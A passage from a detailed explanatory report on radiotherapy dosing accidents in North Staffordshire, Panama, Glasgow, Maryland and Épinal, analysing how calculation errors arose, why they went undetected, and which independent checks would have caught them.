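| 20 cm | 80 cm | 1.55 | 36% |

The IAEA puts the actual underdoses at 5 to 35%, which corresponds to depths of about 2.5 to 20 cm. These are realistic depths for tumours in an adult, so the double correction is enough to explain the whole range. Public Health England's *Safer radiotherapy* (2021) gives 5 to 30%, and the Royal College of Radiologists gives 20 to 30%. A 30% underdose corresponds to a depth of 16.6 cm and a 35% underdose to 19.7 cm, so the two upper limits differ by only about 3 cm of tissue. The sources may have differed in how they counted a few very large patients, or in whether they reported doses for single beams or whole plans.

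Most deep tumours need several beams, and the error differed from beam to beam. For example, a tumour in the middle of the pelvis might be 10 cm from the front and back and 18 cm from each side, and be treated with four beams that should each contribute 50 cGy. With the double correction, the front and back beams would each deliver about 41 cGy and the side beams about 34 cGy each. The total would be 149 cGy instead of 200, about a quarter too low. Over 30 fractions the patient would receive 45 Gy instead of 60. Because the side beams lost more than the other two, the pattern of dose would also no longer match the isodose chart that the oncologist had approved.

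For many patients, the shortfall over the whole course was smaller because only part of their treatment was isocentric. For example, a patient might receive 40 Gy correctly at the standard distance and then be due another 20 Gy from the four beams above. The isocentric part would deliver only about 15 Gy, bringing the total to about 55 Gy instead of 60. That is 8.5% too low, more than twice the 3.5% limit on total uncertainty.

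By the same formula, correcting twice for distance would overdose a patient whose skin was farther away than 100 cm. At 120 cm, the right correction raises the monitor units by 43%, so applying it twice would give the patient 43% too much. The IAEA includes patients at non-standard SSD among those affected but mentions only underdoses, and the Independent reported that the error affected only isocentric patients. Staff probably still calculated the few long-distance treatments from the tables, which required the correction only once.

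### Why did it stay hidden for nine years?

An underdose causes no symptoms that would alert anyone, and a later recurrence looks like an ordinary treatment failure. Overdoses tend to be discovered sooner. In Exeter, a hospital miscalibrated a new cobalt source in February 1988 and gave patients 25% too much radiation. According to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, the error came to light that July. *Radiation dose error undetected for 10 years* (1992), a report in the British Medical Journal, states that many radiotherapists wondered after Exeter whether a systematic underdose might be happening somewhere. One had by then been under way in Stoke-on-Trent for more than five years.

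The error was also hard to notice because it began with the computer's first isocentric plan. The department had done hardly any isocentric work before then, so its doctors based their idea of a normal reaction to the technique, and of how often it failed, almost entirely on underdosed patients. If the underdosing had begun after years of correct treatment, an attentive oncologist might have noticed that results had worsened.

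These patients were also a small minority. The IAEA puts isocentric treatments at 6% of the department's patients over the nine years. If the 1,045 affected patients are that 6%, the department treated about 17,400 people, and the error affected about two new patients a week. The affected patients had different cancers at different stages. Suppose an oncologist had followed 20 similar patients, expected eight recurrences and found 12. Chance alone would produce at least 12 about 6% of the time, so a careful doctor could reasonably have seen the figures and done nothing. A comparison over several years would have been more convincing, and the IAEA recommends that departments audit treatment outcomes because underdoses are so hard to recognise otherwise.

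The error was also hard to spot from the number of monitor units. If the front beam in the pelvic example needs 50 cGy at a depth of 10 cm, where the depth dose is 66.8%, the tables give 75 MU before any distance correction, 61 MU after one correction and 49 MU after two. These figures ignore the small change in depth dose with distance. An experienced planner might question 49 MU, since the monitor units normally exceed the dose at that depth. But everybody knew that the number should be low because the patient was close to the source, and few of the staff had calculated enough isocentric treatments by hand to know how low it should be.

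Nobody outside the hospital was collecting information that could have revealed the problem. In March 1992 the MP Jack Ashley asked the government how many patients had been harmed by too much or too little radiotherapy, and a health minister replied that no such information was available centrally (Hansard, 1992). The Department of Health's inspectorate for patients' radiation exposure, set up only in 1989, had four officials with warrants. They were concentrating on incidents that hospitals had reported, which could not include errors the hospitals did not know about.

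According to the Royal College of Radiologists, hospitals had no legal duty before 2000 to report radiotherapy errors unless faulty equipment had caused them. The regulations of 2000 required hospitals to report doses much greater than intended, but not underdoses. A hospital that repeated the North Staffordshire mistake after 2000 could therefore have left it unreported without breaking those regulations.

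Later underdoses also lasted for years. *News and Events*, a journal's news column, reports that staff in Ottawa underdosed 620 patients from 2004 to 2007 because they used wrong output tables for a low-energy X-ray machine. The shortfall was up to 17% in patients they were trying to cure. The column also reports that an Australian centre gave patients up to 5% too little radiation for two years because of a wrong measurement in its planning system. Neither case involved a double correction, but the patients were no more able to notice the shortfall than those in North Staffordshire.

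### Discovery and disclosure

In 1991 the hospital installed a new planning system, and staff found that its plans differed from the old system's. The old program had handled distance correctly, so the difference presumably appeared when staff compared the new system's monitor units with those they had actually been using. They then discovered that the old program had included the distance correction all along. In effect, the new system happened to provide the independent calculation that the department lacked.

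According to the Independent, the physicist who had made the original mistake discovered it in December 1991. The hospital made it public in February 1992, when two of its consultant oncologists wrote to the surviving patients. In a parliamentary motion, *Cancer Treatment In North Staffs* (1992), the Stoke-on-Trent MP Mark Fisher put the number affected at nearly a thousand, with 447 still living and 500 dead. He asked for an inquiry into whether other health authorities with similar equipment had had comparable problems, whether anyone had been criminally negligent, and what the government's inspectors had been doing.

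Three investigations followed, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1992). The Department of Health sent an inspector to look into the circumstances and any wider lessons. The regional health authority set up an independent inquiry under Sir Peter Baldwin into how the error had happened. North Staffordshire's health authority asked two outside oncologists, Dr Ash of Cookridge Hospital in Leeds and Dr Bates of St Thomas' Hospital in London, to conduct a clinical review of every case.

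### What did Ash and Bates find?

The clinical review covered all patients who received isocentric treatment on the department's two linear accelerators between autumn 1982 and December 1991. Ash and Bates examined each case for a possible effect of the low dose. The Associated Press reported their findings in September 1993, and they published their report in *Clinical Oncology* in 1994.

Ash and Bates judged that an adverse effect was possible in 492 of the 1,045 patients (47%). Of these, 401 had died, and the other 91 were alive but had had a recurrence. The reviewers wrote that it was "impossible to be sure" how many had died because of the underdose and how many would have died anyway.

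The IAEA puts this more strongly, stating that 492 patients developed local recurrences (cancer that returned where it had first grown) "that could be attributed to the error". A reader could easily take this to mean that the error caused 492 recurrences, but the reviewers' own words, quoted by the Associated Press, support only the weaker claim that it may have contributed to them. Ceefax's *Call for radiotherapy review in UK*, a BBC teletext news page from April 1994, likewise reported that nobody had established whether anyone died from the underdosing.

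A hypothetical example shows why the reviewers could not say more. Suppose that the full dose would control the tumour in 60 patients out of 100, and a dose 10% too low would control it in only 30. The dose-response curves for many tumours are steep enough for a drop of that size. Of 100 underdosed patients, 70 would then have a recurrence, including 40 who would have had one even at the full dose. The error would have caused the other 30 recurrences, but nothing in a patient's notes would show whether the underdose was to blame. Researchers could estimate the number of extra recurrences by comparing the group with similar patients who had received the full dose. That would be hard for patients with a mixture of cancers, different underdoses and, often, some correct treatment as well.

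Some of the 492 patients, perhaps most, would have had a recurrence even after a full dose, so 492 is not a count of people harmed. The number harmed is still very unlikely to be zero, since underdoses of 20 or 30% are large enough to reduce tumour control considerably. The review also judged many deaths to be unrelated to the low dose. In September 1992 the Independent reported that 598 of the 989 patients then identified had died. If that figure was right, Ash and Bates must have concluded that the low dose had played no part in about 200 deaths.

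The number of affected patients varies between sources. The reported total rose from 989 in 1992 to 1,045 in the clinical review. The Independent's *pounds 2m for victims of cancer blunder*, an article on the later settlement, gives 1,075, and the Royal College of Radiologists gives 1,094. The best-supported figure is 1,045, because the reviewers examined the cases themselves. A 1994 Ceefax page gives about 500, which is apparently the number of patients who may have been harmed, not the number who were underdosed.

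### Inquiries and compensation

The independent inquiry into the cause had reported by September 1992. It singled out the hospital's principal radiotherapy physicist, who the Independent says made an "error of professional judgement". The physicist returned to work. The inquiry also made 11 recommendations for preventing a repetition, most of which the hospital's general manager said were already in place.

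Solicitors for the patients' families complained of serious omissions in the report. James Evans, who led the claimants' case, said that it paid too little attention to the nine-year delay and to how the error had arisen and come to light. This criticism has some merit. One person's misjudgement explains the first wrong plan fairly well, but not why the department had no check that could find the error in later plans. Whether it had such a check depended on staffing, training and how the hospital had introduced the computer.

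Lawyers for about 100 victims' relatives demanded an immediate admission of liability. The health authority refused to make one before the clinical review was complete.

In April 1994 an independent review body called for radiotherapy departments throughout Britain to review their working practices. Fisher thought the report too weak and wanted the reviews to be compulsory, according to Ceefax's *MP demands radiotherapy reforms* (1994). David Blunkett, the opposition's health spokesman, said the Department of Health had to make sure radiotherapy was up to standard.

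The Department issued guidance on quality management in radiotherapy the following month (Hansard, 1997). The North Staffordshire error may have added urgency to work that was already under way. In May 1991, seven months before the error came to light, the Department had circulated a document called "Quality Assurance in Radiotherapy", and it was paying for a trial of its approach at two centres. The Royal College of Radiologists traces the wider move towards quality systems to the report on Exeter.

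The claims took five years to settle. The hospital admitted a fault but disputed that it had caused harm, and the two sides agreed on £2 million, plus costs, for 95 patients and relatives. Individual payments differed but averaged about £21,000. Evans said that no sum could make up for what they had suffered.

The uncertainty that Ash and Bates described was a legal as well as a medical obstacle. English courts generally ask whether negligence more probably than not caused the injury. In the example above, the error caused 30 of the 70 recurrences, so the probability that it caused any one patient's recurrence is 43%. Each of the 70 patients could fail to prove causation even though the hospital had certainly harmed 30 of them. Such patients had no other route to compensation in Britain. A bill that included no-fault compensation had failed in Parliament, and the government held in 1992 that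 people should seek compensation by proving negligence in court.

### Which checks would have caught it?

A single complete hand calculation would have been enough to reveal the error, because the department's old method was correct when someone used it from beginning to end. If a radiographer had taken the prescription for the first isocentric patient, looked up the depth dose in the tables and corrected once for distance, the result for the front beam in the pelvic example would have been about 61 MU. The treatment sheet would have listed 49 MU. This difference is far larger than the few per cent by which table calculations and planning systems usually disagree.

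Nor would checking every patient have taken much time. With about two new isocentric patients a week, and perhaps four beams for each, a second person would have needed an hour or two a week. Staff had not lost the ability to do such a calculation, at least in 1982, when they had only just stopped doing it for every patient. (Whether they lost it later is a separate question.)

Repeating the department's own procedure would not have revealed the error, because a second radiographer starting from the printout would have divided by the same factor. Checking the arithmetic would not have helped either, because the factor itself was correct.

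Testing the program was necessary, but that alone would not have revealed the error. Public Health England blames the lack of procedures for accepting the planning system, and the Royal College of Radiologists and the IAEA both point to incomplete commissioning. But the program was right, so if the physicists had compared its doses with measurements, the two would have agreed. A test would have shown the error only if it had included what staff did with the printout, with someone taking a plan all the way to the final monitor units and checking them.

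The most direct way to do this was to measure the dose in a phantom. Physicists would plan an isocentric treatment, let the radiographers calculate the monitor units as usual, deliver the beams to the phantom, and read the dose at its centre. In the four-beam example, a detector would have recorded about 149 cGy instead of the planned 200. Measurement was easily accurate enough to detect this difference. Harrison, in *External Beam Treatment Planning*, reviewed five comparisons between hospitals in which measured and stated phantom doses varied with a standard deviation of only 1 to 3.5%.

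In the late 1980s, physicists compared doses at all 64 British radiotherapy centres. Thwaites, Williams and colleagues reported in *A dosimetric intercomparison of megavoltage photon beams in UK radiotherapy centres* that 97% of the beams were within 3% of the stated dose at a reference point. This measurement tests the machine's calibration. Nobody has to make a distance correction to deliver a known number of monitor units under standard conditions, so a department can get an excellent result and still miscalculate every isocentric treatment.

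Measuring the dose on the patient could also have revealed the error. *Errors in radiation oncology* describes a breast treatment planned with the skin at 87 cm but delivered at 100 cm without recalculating the monitor units (MU), which made the dose 26% too low. A diode, a small radiation detector, detected the mismatch. In North Staffordshire, the result would have depended on how staff worked out the expected reading. For the front beam, the plan called for 75 cGy at the point of greatest dose, and the diode would have shown 61 cGy. But if staff had calculated the expected reading from the 49 MU on the treatment sheet, they would also have got 61 cGy and concluded that the dose was correct.

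## Which other accidents passed because nobody recalculated the computer's result?

Other hospitals made the same mistake as North Staffordshire, but when correcting for wedges rather than distance. The IAEA's Safety Reports Series No. 17, published in 2000, describes a collection of radiotherapy accidents as numbered events, without naming the hospitals. It lists the lack of a manual check among the causes of four of them.

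In Events 23 and 31, the computer had already allowed for the wedge when staff allowed for it again by hand. The second correction overdoses the patient by an amount that depends on the wedge and on how many beams have one. In a plan with four equal beams, two of them with wedges that let 72% of the radiation through, the tumour would receive about 19% too much.

In Event 24, the computer had the wrong beam data, so a planner could follow every instruction and still produce a wrong plan. Patients received 15% too much radiation, about four times the 3.5% limit on total uncertainty.

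The errors in Event 30 also involved wedges, and they continued for two years. A technologist studying for an examination discovered them while recalculating old cases by hand for practice. Because the technologist was not looking for errors, this is about as good a test of hand calculation as an accident record can offer. A colleague with the same tables could have found the errors two years earlier.

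A hospital in Maryland had a similar problem with stored data, according to the IAEA. In 1987 it replaced the worn-out source in its cobalt machine. A consulting physicist updated the computer's data for every type of treatment except those with trimmer bars, which sharpen the edge of the beam, because the oncologist had said the hospital would stop using them. About six months later, staff began using trimmer bars to treat the whole brain and took the treatment times from a file still based on the old source, which was a little over half as strong as the new one. Over 13 months, 33 patients received 75% too much radiation.

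The therapy staff in Maryland noticed reddened skin on several patients and occasionally told the oncologist, who judged the reactions normal. The consulting physicist discovered the error only after he heard about the reactions in October 1988 and looked at the file. Twenty of the 33 patients had died by the time the authorities learned of the error, but that number is a poor measure of the harm because people who need whole-brain treatment usually have advanced cancer.

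### Panama, 2000 to 2001

The accident at the Instituto Oncológico Nacional, Panama's public cancer hospital, is the best documented of these cases because a team of foreign experts went there and redid the calculations. The IAEA published their report as *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001).

The hospital treated 70 to 80 patients a day on a single cobalt machine, which ran from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m. Patients with prostate or cervical cancer usually received four beams, from the front, the back and both sides. Shielding blocks in the corners of each beam protected healthy tissue. A physicist entered each block into the planning system by tracing its outline on an electronic tablet and typing in the share of radiation that passed through it, normally 5%.

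The part of the program that drew dose maps accepted at most four blocks per beam. Some patients with cervical cancer had a fifth, in the middle, to protect tissue that surgeons had already operated on. The limit caused no trouble while the physicists needed only a treatment time, because another part of the program calculated the dose at a single point and accepted more than four blocks. Then an oncologist asked for dose maps of the five-block treatments.

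At first the physicists entered four blocks and left out the smallest. The program counted some scattered radiation from a region that the fifth block shielded, so it slightly overestimated the dose. It therefore calculated a treatment time that was too short, and patients received a few per cent less than prescribed. The physicists understood this and accepted it as a temporary solution.

In August 2000 the staff found a method that seemed better. They could trace all the blocks as a single block, with one loop around the inner edges of the whole set and then a second around the outer edges. The program accepted this without a warning, and its diagram showed the blocks in the right places. The method was also quicker, so the staff began using it for pelvic treatments with four blocks or fewer.

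The calculated treatment time was essentially right if the physicist traced the second loop in the opposite direction to the first, but about twice as long as it should have been if both loops went the same way. Nobody had written the new method down, and the physicists did it both ways.

The visiting experts reproduced the fault on a beam 15 cm square. When they entered four corner blocks separately, the program correctly calculated nearly the same dose along the middle of the beam as with no blocks. When they entered the same blocks as two loops in the same direction, the calculated depth dose at 10 cm fell by half, so the program doubled the time needed to deliver the prescribed dose. One small corner block had the same effect, so the fault did not depend on the number of blocks. A group from the M.D. Anderson hospital, who had visited a month earlier, suspected that the program left out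 the scattered radiation when someone entered the data this way, but could not fully explain the fault.

The manual gave no instructions for tracing a block. It stated that the calculation was the same whether users traced the outline clockwise or anticlockwise, but this did not help those drawing two outlines at once. It also told users to verify the results by independent means.

### What the staff in Panama checked

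At the hospital, one physicist copied the treatment times from the printout to the patient's chart, and another compared the two and signed. This double check would catch a copying mistake, but neither physicist recalculated the times. The technologists who treated the patients took no part in the calculation.

In November 2000 the oncologists noticed that some patients had diarrhoea for unusually long, and asked the physicists to review the plans. The physicists found nothing wrong. They had repeated the usual check, which started from the computer's figures, and the charts matched the printouts. More patients fell ill in December. The physicists began to search for a cause in February and found it in March 2001, when they confirmed the error by measuring the dose in a tank of water. The Royal College of Radiologists later wrote that the fine details of how staff carry out a check are critical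 to whether it works, and the November review is an example of this.

The visiting experts worked out what the patients had received by hand, with the kind of calculation that the hospital had not been doing. On a cobalt machine it runs

dose = time × dose rate × field-size factor × depth dose × tray factor

where the dose rate is the one at the depth of greatest dose. For one patient treated in February 2001 the source gave 1.73 Gy per minute and the tray holding the blocks let through 98.2% of the beam. The other figures, with the depth doses rounded, were:

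| Beam | Time (minutes) | Field-size factor | Depth dose | Dose per fraction (Gy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 1.19 | 1.05 | 54% | 1.15 |
| Back | 1.31 | 1.05 | 58% | 1.35 |
| Right | 1.23 | 1.02 | 32% | 0.67 |
| Left | 1.24 | 1.02 | 28% | 0.60 |

The four beams together delivered 3.77 Gy per fraction, compared with about 2 Gy in a normal fraction, and the patient received 94 Gy over 25 fractions. Someone with a calculator and the hospital's own tables could have worked out the dose per fraction in perhaps ten minutes before the first session.

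Even that figure understates the damage, because a gray does more harm to healthy tissue when it comes in large fractions. Physicists convert such a course to the dose that would do the same harm in fractions of 2 Gy:

equivalent dose = D × (d + 3) ÷ (2 + 3)

Here D is the total dose, d is the dose per fraction, and 3 is a constant suited to late damage in the intestine. For this patient the result is 128 Gy. Doubling the dose per fraction therefore did much more than double the biological effect.

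Staff might have noticed the error from the treatment times, without calculating anything. The experts found that a typical beam lasted about 1.2 minutes for the overdosed patients, compared with about 0.6 minutes for ten other patients treated for the same cancers at around the same time. Treatment times lengthen as a cobalt source decays, but this one had lost only about 6% of its strength between August and February, so decay could not account for the difference. Still, 1.2 minutes was not an absurd time, and a therapist who had worked with a source five years older would have seen such times every day. In the evenings, there was also often only one therapist in the room, with no oncologist present.

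The division of work also made it hard for one person to follow a patient's whole case. The physics chart stayed at the hospital with the cobalt machine, while the clinical chart was at another hospital. The oncologist who followed up a patient was usually not the one who had prescribed the treatment.

Outside checks did not find the error either. The IAEA regularly measured the dose from the hospital's machines through a postal programme, and the results were nearly always within 5%. In 1999 auditors recalculated some randomly chosen treatment times by hand and agreed with the planning system to within 1%. Auditors came again in February 2001, when the hospital was overdosing patients. They tested the planning system with an open beam, a wedged beam and a beam with one block, and every result was within 2.1% of the measured dose. Nobody told them that the physicists had a new way of entering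 blocks, and no written procedure described it.

The experts identified 28 overdosed patients, eight of whom had died by the end of May 2001. They judged that radiation had probably caused at least five of these deaths and that cancer had caused one, but they lacked enough information to judge the other two. They examined all 20 survivors, most of whom had bowel injuries, and expected about three quarters of them to develop serious complications, some of which might be fatal.

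The physicists' most serious mistake was not the workaround itself but using it on patients without once comparing the result with a hand calculation or a measurement. Their aim was reasonable, since the old method left a block out of the calculation, and the program appeared to handle the new method correctly. The IAEA recommends both a formal test of any changed procedure and a manual calculation of the time and dose at one point.

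### Glasgow, 2006

Lisa Norris, a 15-year-old with a rare brain tumour called a pineoblastoma, was treated at the Beatson Oncology Centre in Glasgow from 5 to 31 January 2006, according to the Scottish Executive's *Unintended overexposure of patient Lisa Norris during radiotherapy treatment* (2006). She received an overdose because of the part of the calculation that staff still did by hand.

*Preventing Accidental Exposures from New External Beam Radiation Therapy Technologies* (2009), from the International Commission on Radiological Protection, gives the clearest account of how the accident happened. The oncologist prescribed 35 Gy to the whole brain and spine in 20 fractions of 1.75 Gy, followed by 19.8 Gy to the tumour in 11 fractions. In the first 20 fractions, two beams from the sides covered the head and two more covered the spine.

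Until May 2005, planners in Glasgow had the computer calculate the monitor units (MU) for a dose of 1 Gy. Someone then multiplied the result by the dose per fraction, in this case 1.75. That month the hospital upgraded its software, which let the planning system send its results electronically to the rest of the system. For plans sent this way, the computer calculated the monitor units for the full prescribed dose, so nobody needed to multiply the result.

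The hospital had moved all but a few treatments to the new method. Treatments of the brain and spine, of which it gave only about six a year, were among the exceptions, and planners still copied the figures for them onto a paper form. A junior planner prepared this plan, although hospital rules reserved such complicated plans for more senior staff. The planner had the computer calculate the monitor units for the full dose, as in the new method, but wrote them on the old method's form. A colleague then multiplied them by the dose per fraction, as the form required.

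With the illustrative factors from the earlier brain example, each side beam would need about 54 MU for 1 Gy and 95 MU for 1.75 Gy. Scaling the 95 MU by 1.75 again would give 166 MU, an overdose of 75%. The actual overdose was 67% because the planner had also used the wrong number of fractions. ICRP doesn't give the number, but 21 instead of 20 fits exactly. With 21 fractions, the dose per fraction would be 35 ÷ 21 = 1.67 Gy, and multiplying that by 1.75 gives 2.92 Gy, the dose the patient received in each fraction. In the example, the setting would have been 158 MU.

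Published figures for the size of this overdose differ because some are for a single fraction and others for the whole course. Each fraction was 67% too high, and the total after 19 fractions was 55.5 Gy, 58% more than the 35 Gy planned for all 20. The Scottish Government inspector also gave 58% in a note ten years later, but put the intended dose at 30 Gy. The 30 Gy must be a mistake, since 58% more than that would be only 47 Gy.

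Norris died in October 2006, aged 16. The inspector's later note attributes the death to the tumour.

### Why the checkers in Glasgow missed it

A more senior planner checked the calculation and did not find the error. The multiplication was correct, but the figure used in it was wrong. Nothing on the form showed this, because a number of monitor units looks the same whether it is for 1 Gy or 1.75 Gy.

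The printout did show the difference. Epstein (2010), in *Resilience Needed, or Just Good Old Testing?*, goes through the five plans of this type that the hospital made between the upgrade and February 2006, using the inspector's report. They read almost like an experiment:

| Plan | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2005 | The planner did not enter the prescribed dose, so the later multiplication was right |
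| November 2005 | The planner entered it, but the dose per fraction was 1 Gy, and multiplying by 1 changed nothing |
| December 2005 | Norris's plan: staff scaled the monitor units twice and the check missed it |
| January 2006 | A senior planner saw the mismatch in units and corrected the figure |
| February 2006 | The planner made the same error again, and a colleague found it |

The senior planner who corrected the January plan had never done one of these treatments and did not know that the procedure had changed. While copying the figures, the planner noticed that the printout gave monitor units for 175 cGy, but the form required them for 100 cGy. Epstein suggests that inexperience helped. Before the upgrade, the printout had always been for 100 cGy, so people who knew the procedure well had never needed to read that line. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one person and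 one plan.

The January planner corrected the figure, but nobody went back to check Norris's plan, which was already in use. Staff discovered the error partly by luck with the next plan, when Norris had one of the first 20 fractions left. Plans of this type had the status "Rejected" on the printout, apparently because that was the easiest way to stop the computer from sending them electronically. A radiographer asked why. To answer, a senior planner looked at the plan again, saw that the monitor units were wrong, and realised that Norris's had been wrong too.

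According to the inspector's report, quoted in Reuters' *Paperwork error led to teen's radiation overdose*, the principal cause was "a single erroneous entry". That entry explains the arithmetic, but the procedure also made the mistake easy to make. A similar entry in November caused no harm only because of the prescription, and another followed in February. ICRP adds that staffing in treatment planning was well below the recommended level. In the later note, the inspector described the accident as a combination of failures in what should have been a robust quality system.

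Epstein believes that practice runs on the upgraded system would have prevented the accident, and is certain that 100 of them would have shown at least one failure of this kind. To estimate the failure rate, Epstein starts with no assumption about it and counts no failures in 12 plans before the upgrade and four in the five plans after it, which gives (4 + 1) ÷ (17 + 2), or 26% per plan. At that rate, ten practice plans would have shown at least one failure about 95% of the time. The count is debatable because it includes the August plan, which produced the right figure, and because the 12 earlier plans used a procedure in which this error could hardly arise.

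Epstein also doubts that electronic transfer makes patients safer. It prevents copying errors, but it carries a wrong entry everywhere at once, while a person copying a figure may stop and think about it. The Glasgow accident supports both sides. The error arose in one of the few plans that staff still copied by hand, and the January planner caught it while copying by hand. ICRP takes neither side. It advises hospitals to avoid running two methods side by side where possible, and to assign rare treatments to the same one or two staff members every time.

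### Would one hand calculation have been enough?

In each of these accidents, calculating the dose at a single point could have revealed the error, but only if the checker started in the right place.

| Case | What went wrong | What the hand calculation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Events 23 and 31 | Computer and staff both applied the wedge factor | To start from the prescription, not the printout |
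| Event 30 | Wedge errors over two years | Nothing more: a hand calculation did reveal them |
| Event 24 | Wrong beam data in the computer | Tables kept separately from the computer's data |
| Maryland | Data for the old cobalt source | The new source's measured dose rate |
| Panama | Blocks entered in an unsupported way | The hospital's ordinary tables |
| Glasgow | Staff scaled the monitor units twice | To start from the prescription, not the form |

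Testing the program alone would not have revealed errors like the one in North Staffordshire, where staff applied a factor twice. In Glasgow, a checker who calculated the machine setting from the prescribed dose would have got about 95 MU and seen 158 MU on the form.

Errors in stored data require a different precaution, which is to check the calculation with data from outside the computer. In Maryland, a checker who used the dose rate from the new source's calibration would have found that the treatment time was 75% too long, but using the dose rate in the computer's file would have repeated the error. Good commissioning can also catch this sort of error, because the data are wrong before the first patient arrives and can be compared with measurements.

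Commissioning could hardly have caught the error in Panama. The program was accurate for every case the auditors thought of testing, and it failed only when someone entered the blocks in a way nobody had foreseen. Checking each patient's plan doesn't require guessing in advance what might go wrong. A checker who finds that the treatment time is twice what the tables give can catch the error before knowing its cause.

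A hand calculation catches these errors easily partly because they were large. It would probably have missed the earlier Panama shortcut, in which the physicists left out the smallest block, because an error of a few per cent is within the normal disagreement between tables and a planning system. Recalculation also can't catch accidents in which the plan is correct but the machine is set up wrongly. ICRP describes a patient who was to have a narrow beam aimed at malformed blood vessels in the brain. The physicist told the operator to set the opening behind the narrow collimator to "40 40", meaning millimetres, and the operator set it to 40 by 40 centimetres. Radiation passed through the tray around the collimator and reached large areas outside the target, and the patient later died.

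### What accident collections leave out

These cases can't show that a hand calculation nearly always catches the error, or that its absence nearly always causes the accident, because a collection of accidents contains only the errors that got past whatever checks there were.

Suppose that planners in one country make 100 serious errors a year and their colleagues catch 95. The other five harm patients, and investigators find that the check was missing or had failed each time. In a second country, planners make only ten serious errors a year and their colleagues catch five. Investigators again see five accidents, each with a missing or failed check. The two sets of reports could be identical, although checking prevents 95% of the harm in the first country and 50% in the second.

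Prevented errors normally go unrecorded. In the fourth Glasgow plan, a planner noticed the wrong unit, corrected it and carried on. The correction is on record only because an inspector was investigating another patient's overdose.

Accident collections are also incomplete. ICRP warns that their lessons come only from reported accidents, and that others may have gone unreported or may not have happened yet. Most of the cases above were discovered through patients' reactions or by chance, and an underdose would not have caused such reactions.

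Reports of near misses fill part of the gap because they include errors that a colleague caught in time. UKHSA, the UK's health security agency, collects them through a national scheme that every NHS radiotherapy provider subscribes to. Reporting is voluntary, though, so a rise in caught errors may mean that planners are making more errors, that colleagues are checking better, or just that more people are reporting what they catch.

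## How did Épinal lose its independent checks?

The departments described so far had no independent check, or had one that repeated the first calculation, but the Jean Monnet hospital in Épinal, in eastern France, had two independent checks. A separate calculation checked the planning system's monitor units (MU), and staff measured the dose on patients. In May 2004 the hospital changed its technique for treating prostate cancer. Neither check worked with the new technique as it was then set up, so the department dropped both. Over the next 15 months it gave 24 men far too much radiation.

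The health minister ordered an inquiry by Guillaume Wack, of the nuclear safety authority ASN, which also regulates medical radiation, and Françoise Lalande, of the social affairs inspectorate. Wack and Lalande (2007), in *Enquête sur l'accident de radiothérapie d'Epinal*, found no urgent reason for the change. The department was well equipped and had a good reputation, but most of its staff had never worked in another. Bourguignon (2009), in *Radiothérapie*, a set of slides by an ASN commissioner, lists two accelerators, two oncologists, ten radiographers and 600 to 700 patients a year. The hospital had one physicist, at 80% of full time, whom it shared with a private clinic.

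### From fixed to dynamic wedges

Until then the hospital had used fixed wedges, which are metal filters, for its prostate beams. With a dynamic wedge, one of the machine's jaws, the heavy blocks that form the edges of the beam, slides across the field during treatment. One side of the field is exposed for longer than the other, which tilts the dose pattern much as a fixed wedge does. But with no filter in the beam, each monitor unit usually delivers more dose to the middle of the field.

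In the earlier example, a beam needs 233 MU without a wedge and 332 MU through a fixed wedge that transmits 70%. If a dynamic wedge delivers 85% of the open beam's dose per monitor unit (an illustrative figure), the correct setting is 274 MU. A radiographer who sets 332 MU with the dynamic wedge gives the patient 21% too much radiation.

*Synthèse de l'expertise d'évaluation des pratiques de radiothérapie* (2007), by France's radiation protection institute, IRSN, describes this mistake. Staff calculated some plans for fixed wedges but delivered them with dynamic ones. Bourguignon's slides reverse the two wedge types, but that would have given the patients too little radiation rather than too much, so IRSN's version must be right.

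The planning program could handle both kinds of wedge if the user chose the right setting. At the trial in 2012, Wack summed up the accident as a box nobody had ticked, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L'éthique médicale en question au procès des surirradiés d'Épinal*. The radiographers had no guide in French suited to their daily work. Two of them got individual demonstrations, one correct and one containing a mistake. One then taught two colleagues and the other taught three, and all five faithfully copied what they had learned. Wack and Lalande did not hold the radiographers responsible.

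The department therefore handled correct and incorrect plans at the same time. Of 99 patients treated with the new technique, 24 received the overdose, according to a history that ASN published in November 2023. Vogin, Merlin and colleagues (2018) report in *Absence of correlation between radiation-induced CD8 T-lymphocyte apoptosis and sequelae in patients* that staff entered the monitor units by hand. The treatment machine presumably could not detect that a value had been calculated for a different kind of wedge.

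### Why the old checks could not simply carry on

Wack and Lalande concluded that the independent calculation and the measurements on patients could have led staff to correct the error, had the department kept them. That is true only if someone had adapted them first. Suppose the independent calculation still used the factor for a fixed wedge. With the figures above, it would have given these results:

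| Plan | Machine setting | Old check | Check with the dynamic factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly calculated | 274 MU | 332 MU | 274 MU |
| Calculated for a fixed wedge | 332 MU | 332 MU | 274 MU |

The old check would have flagged every correct plan and passed every dangerous one. Staff who saw it flag plans they knew were correct had some reason to stop using it, but no reason to treat patients without a replacement.

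Measurements on the patient would have worked better if staff had compared them with the dose in the plan, because the readings would have been about 21% too high only for the overdosed patients. If staff had instead calculated the expected reading from the monitor units and the old wedge factor, the measured reading would have been about 21% higher than expected for every patient.

Repairing the check required ordinary physics work. Someone had to measure the dose per monitor unit with the dynamic wedge and enter the results into the check. The measurements had to cover a range of field sizes because the jaw travels further across a wide field. With those figures on paper, a colleague could also have recalculated a beam by hand. The physicist told the court that the safety programs were a personal project, written outside working hours, and that there were a limited number of nights to work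 on them. According to other testimony, reported in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Procès des surirradiés d'Épinal*, the physicist had been asking for a second physicist since 2000.

Understaffing explains why nobody updated the checks, but not why the new technique had to start before the checks were ready. One radiographer described a physicist working without a safety net and trying to bring in more modern technology than the nearby hospital in Nancy. One phantom measurement for a single plan from each of the two radiographers who had seen the demonstrations would probably have shown the difference.

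The settings were wrong from the first patient, when a radiographer entered them under the physicist's guidance. The physicist saw the figures on the calculation sheet but missed the mistake. A figure like 332 MU would not have stood out, because it is normal for a beam with a wedge.

### Discovery and toll

The patients had no unusual reactions during treatment, and the first symptoms appeared in January 2005. Their family doctors referred the men to gastroenterologists, who found radiation damage to the rectum. Five had severe injuries by May and ten by August. One of the specialists, in Nancy, raised the alarm. The hospital's own oncologists did not routinely call patients back after treatment, and tended to regard such injuries as a normal side effect of a cure.

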